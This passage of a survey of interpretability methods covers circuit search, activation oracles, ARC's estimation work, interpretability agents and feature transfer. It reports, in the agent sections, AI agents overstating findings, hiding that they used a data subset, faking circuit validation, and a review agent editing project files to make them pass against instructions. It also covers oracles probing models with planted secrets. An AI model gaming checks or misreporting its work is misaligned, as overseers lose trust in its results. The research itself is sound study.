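The last method calculates gradients at five points between the two prompts instead of only at the start, and it did best on average across the benchmark. Patching every connection did badly on Qwen, perhaps because it was too slow for Mueller and colleagues to run on as many examples.

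A score near zero is less impressive than it looks, because large circuits dominate the average. If every circuit with less than 1 percent of the connections failed completely, the score would rise by only about 0.01. A stricter test used a model the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit. A perfect ranking of the connections would score 1 on this test, and a random ranking would score about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81, and patching every connection scored only 0.28. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a contest that used the benchmark, says combining several methods helped, as did filtering out parts whose effects were unstable.

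Circuit search saves researchers from running a long series of patching experiments, but a person still has to choose each behaviour and explain the circuit the search finds. In the Chinchilla study, explaining the parts was harder than finding them, so the search seems to automate the easier task.

Another set of tests in MIB bears on the harder half. A researcher proposes that a model uses a certain variable, and software looks for where the model stores it. In adding 17 and 25, for example, a model might store the fact that it has to carry a one. If the researcher replaces that stored value with the value from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

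For multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, the best method located the position of the right answer well. At the best layer, 91 to 100 percent of such swaps had the predicted effect, depending on the model. For carrying in arithmetic, the best result was 65 percent in Llama and no better than chance in Gemma 2. The models may not have a carrying variable, or may store it in a form that these methods can't detect. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons for finding variables. Software can test a researcher's guess quickly, but if the search fails, the researcher still has to come up with a better guess.

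### Turning a network into a program

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that turns a trained network into readable code fully automatically. MIPS works on small recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers as memory between items.

1. MIPS searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. It rewrites the network's weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, and rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
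3. It records the network's memory at every step of many additions. The values form four tight clusters, which MIPS treats as two bits with four possible combinations. It can then write a table of how the bits change with each new pair of digits.
4. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python program.

The program does ordinary binary addition with carrying. It outputs a 1 when an odd number of the two digits and the carried bit are 1, and it carries a 1 when at least two of them are. When the memory holds whole numbers instead of bits, the clusters are evenly spaced, and MIPS looks for the spacing. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5.

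MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote correct programs for 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. MIPS's successes include running totals and simple laws of motion. It could add in binary but not in base 3, and it failed to extract a program for finding the largest number so far.

Some failures came from noise in the network's memory, which put a few wrong entries into the table. Michaud and colleagues note that a person can still see the rule in such a table, while the search for an exact formula fails. In other cases, such as finding the most common digit in a list, the networks used continuous quantities that don't form clusters.

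For the 32 solved tasks, MIPS removed all the human work between training the network and reading the program. Its output is closer to a complete account than anything researchers have produced for a language model, because the program covers everything the network was trained to do. People still have to check that the program works on inputs outside the tests. The researchers did this for binary addition with a formal proof tool, partly by hand.

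But MIPS depends on conditions that language models don't meet. Each network had one task and performed it perfectly, because the researchers dropped any task their networks couldn't learn perfectly. Sixteen of the 62 networks needed only one number as memory, and the largest needed 81. Some of the search also grows too fast for more computing power to help much. MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to combinations of bits, and there are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. Michaud and colleagues list transformers and much larger networks as future work.

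### Training a model to read activations

Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, without identifying circuits or programs. Pan and colleagues proposed this task in 2024 and called it LatentQA. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended it to a much wider range of questions.

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that researchers train further. Its prompt contains some placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Software takes activations from the original model and adds them to the oracle's residual stream at the placeholders:

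h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, v is the vector from the original model, and the bars denote length. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the software shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. Vectors from any layer are therefore added at a comparable strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some are questions about an instruction the original model received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, and researchers can generate as many of these examples as they like from any text. Training took 10 hours on one data-centre chip for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter model.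 At $2 an hour, that costs $20 and $180.

The main tests used models with planted secrets. One group of models had learned to hint at a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Another model followed hidden instructions in its prompt, and the oracle scored 59 percent against 52. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that needs no access to activations beat the oracle. The strongest method of that kind has the model continue a phrase like "The secret is".

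An oracle can also answer correctly without revealing anything about what the model itself had worked out, because it might use the activations to reconstruct the original text and then answer from that. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people and then gave them only a person's name. Since the text contained nothing else, an oracle could learn the person's favourite food only from what the model had recalled. Oracles for open models answered about 14 percent of such questions correctly, up from about 5 percent without oracle training, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35 percent correctly.

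In 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when trained on all three kinds of example. This is some evidence that the method improves with more training data, but a million examples is small by the standards of language models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports problems with both the LatentQA data and the token-prediction task. It suggests using better questions and activations from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task that needs no human answers.

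Predictive concept decoders, also from late 2025, are trained interpreters with a readable intermediate step. An encoder compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder that sees only this list predicts what the model will do or answers a question about it. In an invented example, the list contains "question about medicine" and "user is a child", and the decoder has to predict from these that the model will suggest asking a parent. The developers report that the system can detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and concepts that researchers have implanted. They also found that automated labels fit the concepts better as training data increased.

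With a trained interpreter, researchers don't have to design a new experiment for every question, but they still have to know what to ask and find some way to check the answer.

### Could a trained interpreter understand the whole model?

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that this approach combines the ambition of full reverse-engineering with the practicality of answering useful questions. Researchers would choose a task that an AI assistant could do well only by learning about a model's internals, such as predicting what happens when someone changes an activation. They would train the assistant on a very large amount of data and use something like the concept list to give people access to what it learns. The post argues that a large enough assistant, trained on enough data, should presumably come to understand the model completely.

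The lists could also become more informative. Logical formulas could show how concepts combine, which a plain list can't do. Training could reward explanations that help a person predict the model's behavior, using another language model in place of the person.

One problem is that the interpreter is itself an unexplained neural network. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles give answers without showing the reasoning behind them, so researchers can't build one finding on another as they do with circuits. The oracles also often guess, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. People can inspect a concept list, but they still don't understand how the encoder produces it.

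Correct answers for training are scarce too. Researchers know the answer when they planted the secret or wrote the instruction themselves. They don't have answers for mechanisms that nobody has explained, and the circuits people have found by hand are too few and too incomplete to supply them. A reader commenting on *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* raises a similar question about how to train AI overseers when their answers are hard to verify, for instance when a model cheats in ways that fool expert programmers. Predicting the effects of changes to a model looks like the most promising training task in the proposal because it largely avoids this problem, since researchers can make each change and see what happens.

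However, an interpreter can predict a model's behavior without explaining it. An oracle that answers "moon" has found the secret, which may be all that a safety team needs, but it hasn't shown how the model avoids saying the word. An interpreter could even predict every change perfectly by containing a copy of the model and running it, and people would understand no more than they could from the parameter file. The argument for complete understanding therefore depends on the readable step in the middle, and on whether more computing makes that step more informative as well as the predictions more accurate. Better-fitting concept labels are encouraging, but labels alone don't explain how the model works.

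### Competing with random sampling

ARC, the publisher of AlgZoo, wants a test of explanations that doesn't rely on human judgement. The usual way to estimate how often a network produces a certain output is to run it on many random inputs and count. ARC reasons that if an explanation captures how the network works, it should allow an estimate at least as accurate for the same amount of computing.

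*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* compares this to studying a combination lock with X-rays. A three-digit lock has 1,000 combinations. If the X-ray shows that the first digit must be 8, this partial knowledge of the mechanism leaves only 100 to try.

Suppose a single neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. Its average output is then exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. ARC's algorithms calculate averages, variances and more complicated statistics from the weights, one layer at a time, without running the network.

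The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computing. Their advantage was even larger for rare outputs, which could matter a great deal for safety because a million random inputs would probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion.

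But these networks had random weights, so they hadn't learned anything that needed explaining. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the methods clearly must handle trained networks to be useful in practice. *Competing with sampling* describes some progress on trained networks with two layers, but ARC would consider matching sampling on the 432-parameter network from AlgZoo a major breakthrough. The general claim, that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, is still a conjecture. *Low probability estimation* suggests that it could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet".

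A numerical target lets anyone compete to improve on it. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest for better algorithms on random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. One entrant reports that language models did almost all the work on their entry.

ARC's test removes the need for a person to judge whether an explanation is good enough, but people or their AI tools still have to invent the estimation methods. The test also doesn't require an explanation to be readable. A developer might use an algorithm that passed it to predict that a model will do something dangerous once in ten million conversations, without anyone being able to explain why.

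## Can AI agents do the research, and can their findings be checked?

Search algorithms can find the parts of a model that matter for a behaviour, but someone still has to work out what those parts do. An interpretability agent is an AI system that attempts this harder job by designing and running its own experiments on a model and revising its explanation based on the results. Developers could run thousands of copies at once, so agents might replace most of the researcher-days in the earlier estimates. That would help only if the explanations were correct and people could check them.

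### The agent's loop

A language model that labels a feature in one pass has only the passages it is given, while an agent can collect more evidence. An early example was MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues presented in 2024. It studied neurons in vision models by generating and editing images to see what they responded to, and used the results to refine its hypotheses.

Newer agents do the same with text and with changes to a model's activations. Suppose an agent has to explain an attention head in a small transformer that outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The investigation might go like this:

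1. **Observation.** The agent writes code to record where the head attends, and finds that it attends equally to every letter so far.
2. **Hypothesis.** It proposes that the head averages a signal from an earlier layer that marks each "x".
3. **Experiment.** It plans to change one "a" to an "x" and measure the head's output. If the head averages, the change should be a tenth as large after 100 letters as after 10. If it counts, the change should be the same size.
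4. **Code.** It writes and runs the program for this test, and fixes the code if it crashes.
5. **Revision.** If the change is the same size in both cases, the agent records that averaging was wrong and goes back to step 2.

### Circuits with known answers

The transformer in this example comes from a benchmark by Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They wanted circuits with a known correct explanation that a language model couldn't remember from published papers. They used 84 small transformers, each built from a short program for a task such as counting or sorting. Extra training gave these networks more natural weights but kept the role of each part, so the researchers could read the correct role of all 163 parts from the programs.

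The researchers told their agent, HyVE, which parts belonged to each circuit. It had to assign each part one of five roles, describe what the part does, and then work out the whole circuit's task. Two language models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted. In the table, a description score of 1 would mean every description was correct.

| Model running the agent | Correct role labels | Description score | Tasks identified | Code runs without errors |
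|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores on role labels overstate how good the agents are. One label is correct for 72 of the 163 parts, so an agent that always chose it would score 44 percent. The descriptions are closer to what a complete account would need, and the best agent scored only 0.59 on them.

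According to Khan and colleagues, the stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. More of the failures came during validation, when an agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that crashed or left a hypothesis unresolved. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half of its code runs failed. Better software might fix the crashes, but incomplete tests are more worrying because a wrong explanation can pass them.

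These circuits are also tiny, with an average of two parts each. The researchers then tried a more realistic case, a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of its 10 parts correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. Other researchers had already published an analysis of that circuit, so some of the models' answers might have come from their training data.

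### Refining labels and finding features

Agents can also study the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which one agent improves feature descriptions and another looks for features worth describing.

The first agent starts from an ordinary one-pass label. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that shouldn't, runs them through the model, and scores the label in seven ways. Then it rewrites the label to fix the weakest scores. For example, one feature's original label described knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responds to informal French on those subjects. When two different descriptions fit about equally well, the agent reports both.

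After up to four rounds of revision, one of the revised labels ranked above the original for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. But the original label competes with four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 percent of the time by chance. Gemini and Claude were close to that rate, and GPT-4o mini was well below it. These figures therefore don't show that revision usually improves a label, although it did in the French example.

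Revision is at least affordable. It cost 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini, about 34 times as much as a one-pass label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that it would cost 12 cents per feature with GPT-5.4. At those prices, revision for a billion features would cost about $6 million with GPT-4o mini or $124 million with GPT-5.4.

The second agent compares groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, and looks for features that are much more active in one group than in the others. For five language families, its statistical tests produced 8,353 candidates, and a language model kept 69 of them. The method needs labelled groups of prompts, so it can't find a concept that nobody has thought to look for.

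The researchers also tried this agent on one of the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues had trained to be readable. It found two of the four neurons that Gao's team had identified by hand in their work on quotation marks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say this reduced the analysis time from about one researcher-day to under two minutes. But in that day, Gao's team explained a whole circuit, including how its parts work together, and the two neurons the agent missed are central to that explanation.

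### Searching a dictionary of 131,072 features

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on a harder search. They gave each agent a concept, such as Portuguese, cats or job postings, and asked it to find the best matching feature among the 131,072 in one layer's dictionary. The model under study was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions. An agent could submit up to 64 texts at a time and see which features they activated most, or test particular candidates. It could run any number of tests before choosing one feature.

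The benchmark has 20 such concepts, each with a reference feature that experts selected with the help of Neuronpedia. It scores the agent's choice in three ways. Prominence depends on how highly the feature ranks in the dictionary on texts about the concept, and a score of 100 matches the experts' feature. Selectivity measures how well the feature's activations separate those texts from similar ones, such as an English text about Portuguese. Steering measures what happens when researchers turn the feature up while the model writes:

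steering score = 100 × (T − C) / 4

T is an AI judge's rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the concept appears in the text. C is the rating without steering or with a random direction turned up, whichever is higher. If turning up a feature for cats raises the rating from 0.5 to 2.5, the score is 50.

| Who chose the features | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
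| Experts | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

Kimi K3 had the highest average and GPT-5.6 Luna the lowest. The best agents chose features that detect a concept almost as well as the experts' features but have only about half as much effect on what the model writes. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers set the steering strength. They used a fixed strength for each expert feature but adjusted it for the agents' features on a few trial prompts.

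Some of the agents' experiments were good. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that responded to sentences about cats with an activation of 33. The agent then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 25. The candidate was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it and went on to find the same feature as the experts.

In other cases, an agent ran the right test and misread the result. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 compared the same sentence in three languages, then chose a feature that was more active on the English version (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). When looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose one that had an activation of 70 on a medical history with no symptoms, and described that activation as negligible in its report.

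Sometimes a feature other than the experts' choice is also a good answer. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found one that separated the test texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature (88.8 against 85.0). But it is only weakly active, so it scored 4 for prominence, which lowered its average to 64. A researcher who wanted to make the model write Portuguese might still prefer it.

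### Why matching the experts can mislead

One way to test an agent on a real model is to give it a circuit that people have already explained and compare its explanation with theirs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* does this for six published circuits. Two perform the name task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M, another small language model. The others compare years, complete acronyms, recall the colour of an object and keep track of which object is in which box. The largest circuit has 64 attention heads.

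The agent used Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers told it which parts were in the circuit, and it studied each one separately. It could see where a head attends and which words a part promotes, and it could replace a part's output with that part's output from another prompt. On average, it used these tools 14 times per part over four or five rounds. Claude then grouped the parts with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 matched the descriptions to the published ones.

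For example, the agent investigated head 9.9, one of the name movers in GPT-2 small. It planned tests with other verbs, swapped names, a third person, and a company and its client in place of two people. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes their name, which is close to the published description. But it left out the S-inhibition heads that steer head 9.9 away from the wrong name. It also claimed that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

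Across the six circuits, the agent's answers came fairly close to those of the human experts. So did those of a simpler system, in which Claude saw one batch of experimental results and wrote its explanations in a single pass. The researchers give three reasons not to trust this comparison as evidence that agents are nearly as good as experts, or that running their own experiments doesn't help them much.

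One problem is that the published answers may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. In a follow-up check of 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time. In the box-tracking circuit, several heads in a large group also didn't behave as the published description says. An agent that describes such heads correctly can lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

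Comparing only the final answers also ignores how each system reached them. The agent tested its hypotheses on new kinds of sentences and revised them, which the single-pass system couldn't do. If both arrive at the published description, they get the same score, even though the single-pass system may have guessed.

The third reason is memory. Like GPT-5, Claude could describe the name circuit in GPT-2 small, including the head numbers, without seeing any experiments. This was hard to notice during the test because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it didn't know the published findings, but it often guessed a similar algorithm.

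To see how much the answers depended on the experiments, the researchers mixed the real results with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

With α at 0, the system gets the real results, and with α at 1, it gets only noise. Accuracy on the name task changed little until α passed 0.7, then dropped sharply. Memory alone can't explain the answers, because noise wouldn't affect a system that relied only on memory. But memory may explain why accuracy stayed high when more than half of the result was noise, or Claude may still have been able to detect the real pattern.

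### Swapping parts instead of asking experts

The same researchers propose a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. In GPT-2 small, for example, heads 9.9 and 10.0 are both name movers. If they do the same job, swapping them should do less damage than swapping head 10.0 with an induction head.

The researchers swap the weights that decide where a head attends separately from the weights that decide what it copies, and average the two effects on the model's predictions. This gives a distance for every pair of heads. They can then score how well each head fits the group that the agent put it in:

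fit = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If head 10.0 had an average distance of 0.10 from the other name movers and 0.25 from the nearest other group, its fit would be 0.6. A negative fit means a head is more similar to another group than to its own.

In the real data, head 10.0 was closer to the other name movers than to the other groups. In five of the six circuits, the human researchers' groups had average fits between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups had average fits between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, which was better than random but usually worse than the human groups.

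This test measures whether an agent has grouped the right heads, but not whether it has described them correctly. An agent that grouped all the name movers but called them "punctuation heads" would score just as high. Even the groups made by humans scored only 0.02 on the colour task. Either the heads in those groups don't have much in common, or the test misses some of what they share.

The test would also take a lot of computing on a large model, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of heads. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads, which form about 13 million pairs. Two swaps per pair on 40 examples each, as in this study, would mean running the model about a billion times.

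### Agents that review research

In his November 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan called the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Most experiments need only a model and some computing, and researchers can test many claims by changing the model and seeing what happens. But he argued that the bottleneck had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it. In one of his examples, an agent claimed to have validated a circuit, but its code only checked whether the circuit's parts were on a list the agent had been given.

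*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an agent that Chenhao Tan and his co-workers built to review research. It reads a project's report and runs its code to check whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they hold for other models or data.

They tested it on 30 interpretability projects: ten written by people, ten in which AI agents tried to replicate published work, and ten in which AI agents studied open questions. More than 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, often because of missing software or code that didn't run.

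Some failures were more serious. An agent studying the name task wrote that its results "strongly" supported its hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2 percent of the model's performance, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent ran the full dataset and got a better result, 0.72, but a reader of the agent's report couldn't have known where the 0.66 came from.

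Human experts reviewed the same projects with the same checklists and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. Its judgements agreed with theirs more than 80 percent of the time. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running code, agreement fell to about 45 percent on average.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many problems both the experts and MechEvalAgent missed. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, or 77 percent. If it also caught 77 percent of all the problems, the 118 it found would mean there were about 153 in total. The experts and MechEvalAgent found 138 between them, so both would have missed about 15. The real number is probably higher, because problems that are hard for people to notice may be hard for an AI reviewer too.

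The experts were three of the authors, and each project had only one reviewer, so the comparison depends heavily on individual judgement. MechEvalAgent also made some of the mistakes it was supposed to catch. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, even though it was told not to. Stricter instructions mostly stopped this, but it still sometimes changed code it was supposed to run exactly as written. Chenhao Tan said in his talk that he and his co-workers didn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

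### What 10,000 hours of review would buy

Suppose agents write a million explanations, and people spend an hour checking each one in a random 1 percent sample. This would take 10,000 hours, or about 5.6 person-years. The experts who worked with Bai and colleagues needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, and at that rate the review would take about 12 person-years. But they were checking whole projects with code, and a description of one feature might take less time.

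A sample of this size gives a precise estimate of the overall error rate. If reviewers find that 500 of 10,000 explanations are wrong, they can be fairly confident that between 4.6 and 5.4 percent of the whole million are wrong. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of explanations they check rather than the share of the total, so the same 10,000 hours would be about as informative for a billion explanations. Checking 1 percent of a billion would take about 5,600 person-years.

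Finding the mistakes is much harder than estimating how many there are. At an error rate of 5 percent, about 50,000 of the million explanations are wrong, and the reviewers have found only 500 of them. To correct the rest, someone would have to check the other 990,000 explanations or find a pattern in the mistakes that software could search for.

A random sample is especially bad at finding rare mistakes. Suppose 20 of the million features are active when the model is deceiving someone, but agents have labelled them as something harmless, such as politeness. A 1 percent sample has about an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) of including none of the 20. Even if reviewers found no mistakes in their sample, there could still be about 300 in the full set. Paying special attention to features with worrying labels wouldn't help reviewers find a dangerous feature with a harmless label.

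The estimated error rate also depends on how good the reviewers are. The experts in the MechEvalAgent study found 87 of the 138 known problems, or 63 percent. If reviewers missed mistakes at the same rate, a true error rate of 5 percent would look like 3.2 percent. Checking more explanations would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias. Mixing in explanations already known to be wrong would be a way to measure it. Some of these could come from circuits with known answers, like those Khan and colleagues used.

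Checking explanations one at a time also doesn't show whether they work together. If each explanation has a 95 percent chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, an account that depends on ten of them has about a 60 percent chance of being entirely right. To check the account of a whole circuit, reviewers would have to test its explanations together, for example by using them to predict the effect of changing several parts of the model at once.

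## Does work on one model carry over to the next?

By the time researchers finished a complete account of one frontier model, its developer would probably have replaced it. Researchers could reuse most of the account if the new model worked in much the same way, but otherwise they would have to start again. The amount of work in the long run therefore depends on carry-over, the share of the work on one model that researchers needn't repeat for its successor.

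General knowledge carries over most easily. Once researchers knew about induction heads, they could look for them in any transformer. Methods such as attribution patching mostly need some new software for each architecture. Dictionaries are harder to reuse, because each one lists directions in a particular model's activations, and those directions mean nothing in another model. A label such as "drug names" could apply to any model, but someone has to find the matching feature first. A circuit diagram that includes head 9.9 is no use if a different head has the same function in the new model.

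### A periodic table of features

The universality hypothesis is that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued for it in *Zoom In* (2020), based on their work on vision models. They had found curve detectors in four networks with different architectures, including InceptionV1. Some simple features also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects.

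They called this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons can be active on many of the same pictures and still detect different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies. A convincing test would have to show that the same features form in many models and that similar weights connect them.

If the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up most of what they found in a new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

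### The same algorithm in different heads

Language models offer a simple test, because researchers can train the same architecture on the same data several times, changing only the random starting point. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 trained this way. For each neuron in one copy, they searched the other four for the neuron whose activations matched it most closely over 100 million tokens. Some neurons will match by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

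excess correlation = average best match with real neurons − average best match with random mixtures of neurons

If a neuron's best matches averaged 0.8 and the random mixtures reached 0.2, its excess correlation would be 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues counted neurons above 0.5 as universal, though they acknowledged that this threshold had no principled basis. Only 1.3 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) met it, and 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small. They varied only the starting point because they assumed it was the smallest possible change, so models from different generations should share even fewer neurons.

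*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports that the models' predictions got significantly worse when researchers removed the few universal neurons. These neurons appear early in training, and more than 80 percent of them are still universal at later stages. The models may have more in common than the low count of shared neurons suggests. Because of superposition, two models could represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, and this test would miss it.

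Circuits carry over better, at least as descriptions of an algorithm. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. It used a search algorithm to find circuits for four simple tasks, including the name and year tasks, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

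Individual heads often changed function. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Head 5.9 was the main successor head until near the end of training, when head 11.0 replaced it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout these changes.

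The algorithm for the name task stayed the same too. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the work at each step went through the expected kinds of heads. The share was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that act directly on the answer, including in the larger models. A researcher with an old circuit diagram would therefore know which kinds of heads to look for, but would have to find them again.

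She would also have to check what they do in the new model. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads hurt performance by lowering the score of the right name, but in Pythia they mostly help by lowering the score of the wrong one. The smallest Pythia model that could do the task didn't use duplicate-token heads, while larger ones did. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more parts, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

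This study also gives an idea of how much work general knowledge can save. Earlier researchers had found name movers and successor heads and written tests for recognising them, so Tigges and colleagues could score heads at many stages of training without analysing each one from scratch. However, all four tasks were easy enough for small models, and all the models came from one family. Tigges and colleagues think the results may well be less consistent on harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways.

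### Moving a dictionary to another model

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. A dictionary is easiest to reuse between a base model and its fine-tuned version. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Kissane and colleagues that dictionaries trained on the base model often work well on the fine-tuned one.

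Models of different sizes need a translation step. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned a simple formula that converts one model's activations into another's:

h_B ≈ P · h_A + b

h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same text, P is a table of numbers, and b is an offset. A second formula translates in the other direction. To use a small model's dictionary on a large model, software translates the large model's activations into the small model's, applies the dictionary, and translates the result back.

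The transferred dictionaries were much worse than ones trained for the purpose. When Chen and colleagues moved a dictionary from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to the 9-billion one, the share of variation it failed to explain rose from 0.21 to 0.42. This is partly because the smaller model's activations have only 2,304 numbers, so the transferred features can't cover all the directions in the larger model.

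A transferred dictionary is still a useful starting point. In two small Pythia models, training from one took 30 to 50 percent less computing than training from scratch to reach the same high quality. This reduces the computing needed to find features, but their labels don't automatically carry over, because features can change as training continues.

A more ambitious approach is to give several models a single dictionary from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of features. Half the time, training selects the active features using all four models together, and the other half using one model picked at random, so that the dictionary can later be used with any one model alone. The shared dictionary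 explained 96.6 percent as much variation as four separate ones.

Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and attached new models to it, training only an encoder and a decoder for each. The frozen dictionary worked as well as a dedicated one for a fine-tuned version of Llama and for a Tencent model from outside the original families. For Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture, it worked 97 percent as well. Because the features stay fixed, they keep their labels when a new model is attached.

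This is the best evidence so far that labels can carry over between model families, but it has gaps. By a strict standard, the automated labels were clear in only about 11 percent of cases, although ordinary dictionaries did no better. Scores for how well the labels fit correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for the features' effects on the output correlated at only 0.48. Two models can have the same feature for a concept and use it differently, so a feature's label may carry over even if the circuit around it doesn't.

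The models were also tiny by frontier standards, and the dictionary covered one layer of each. A frozen dictionary can't gain an entry for a concept that only the new model has. Rare concepts account for so little of the total variation that a dictionary could score 97 percent and still miss many of them.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

Researchers who want to know what is new in a model need a method that looks for differences as well as similarities. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two or more models at once. For models A and B, it works like this:

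1. Software runs both models on the same text and records their activations, a_A and a_B. If the models divide text into different tokens, it first lines up stretches that cover the same words.
2. An encoder combines the two sets of activations into a single list of feature values:

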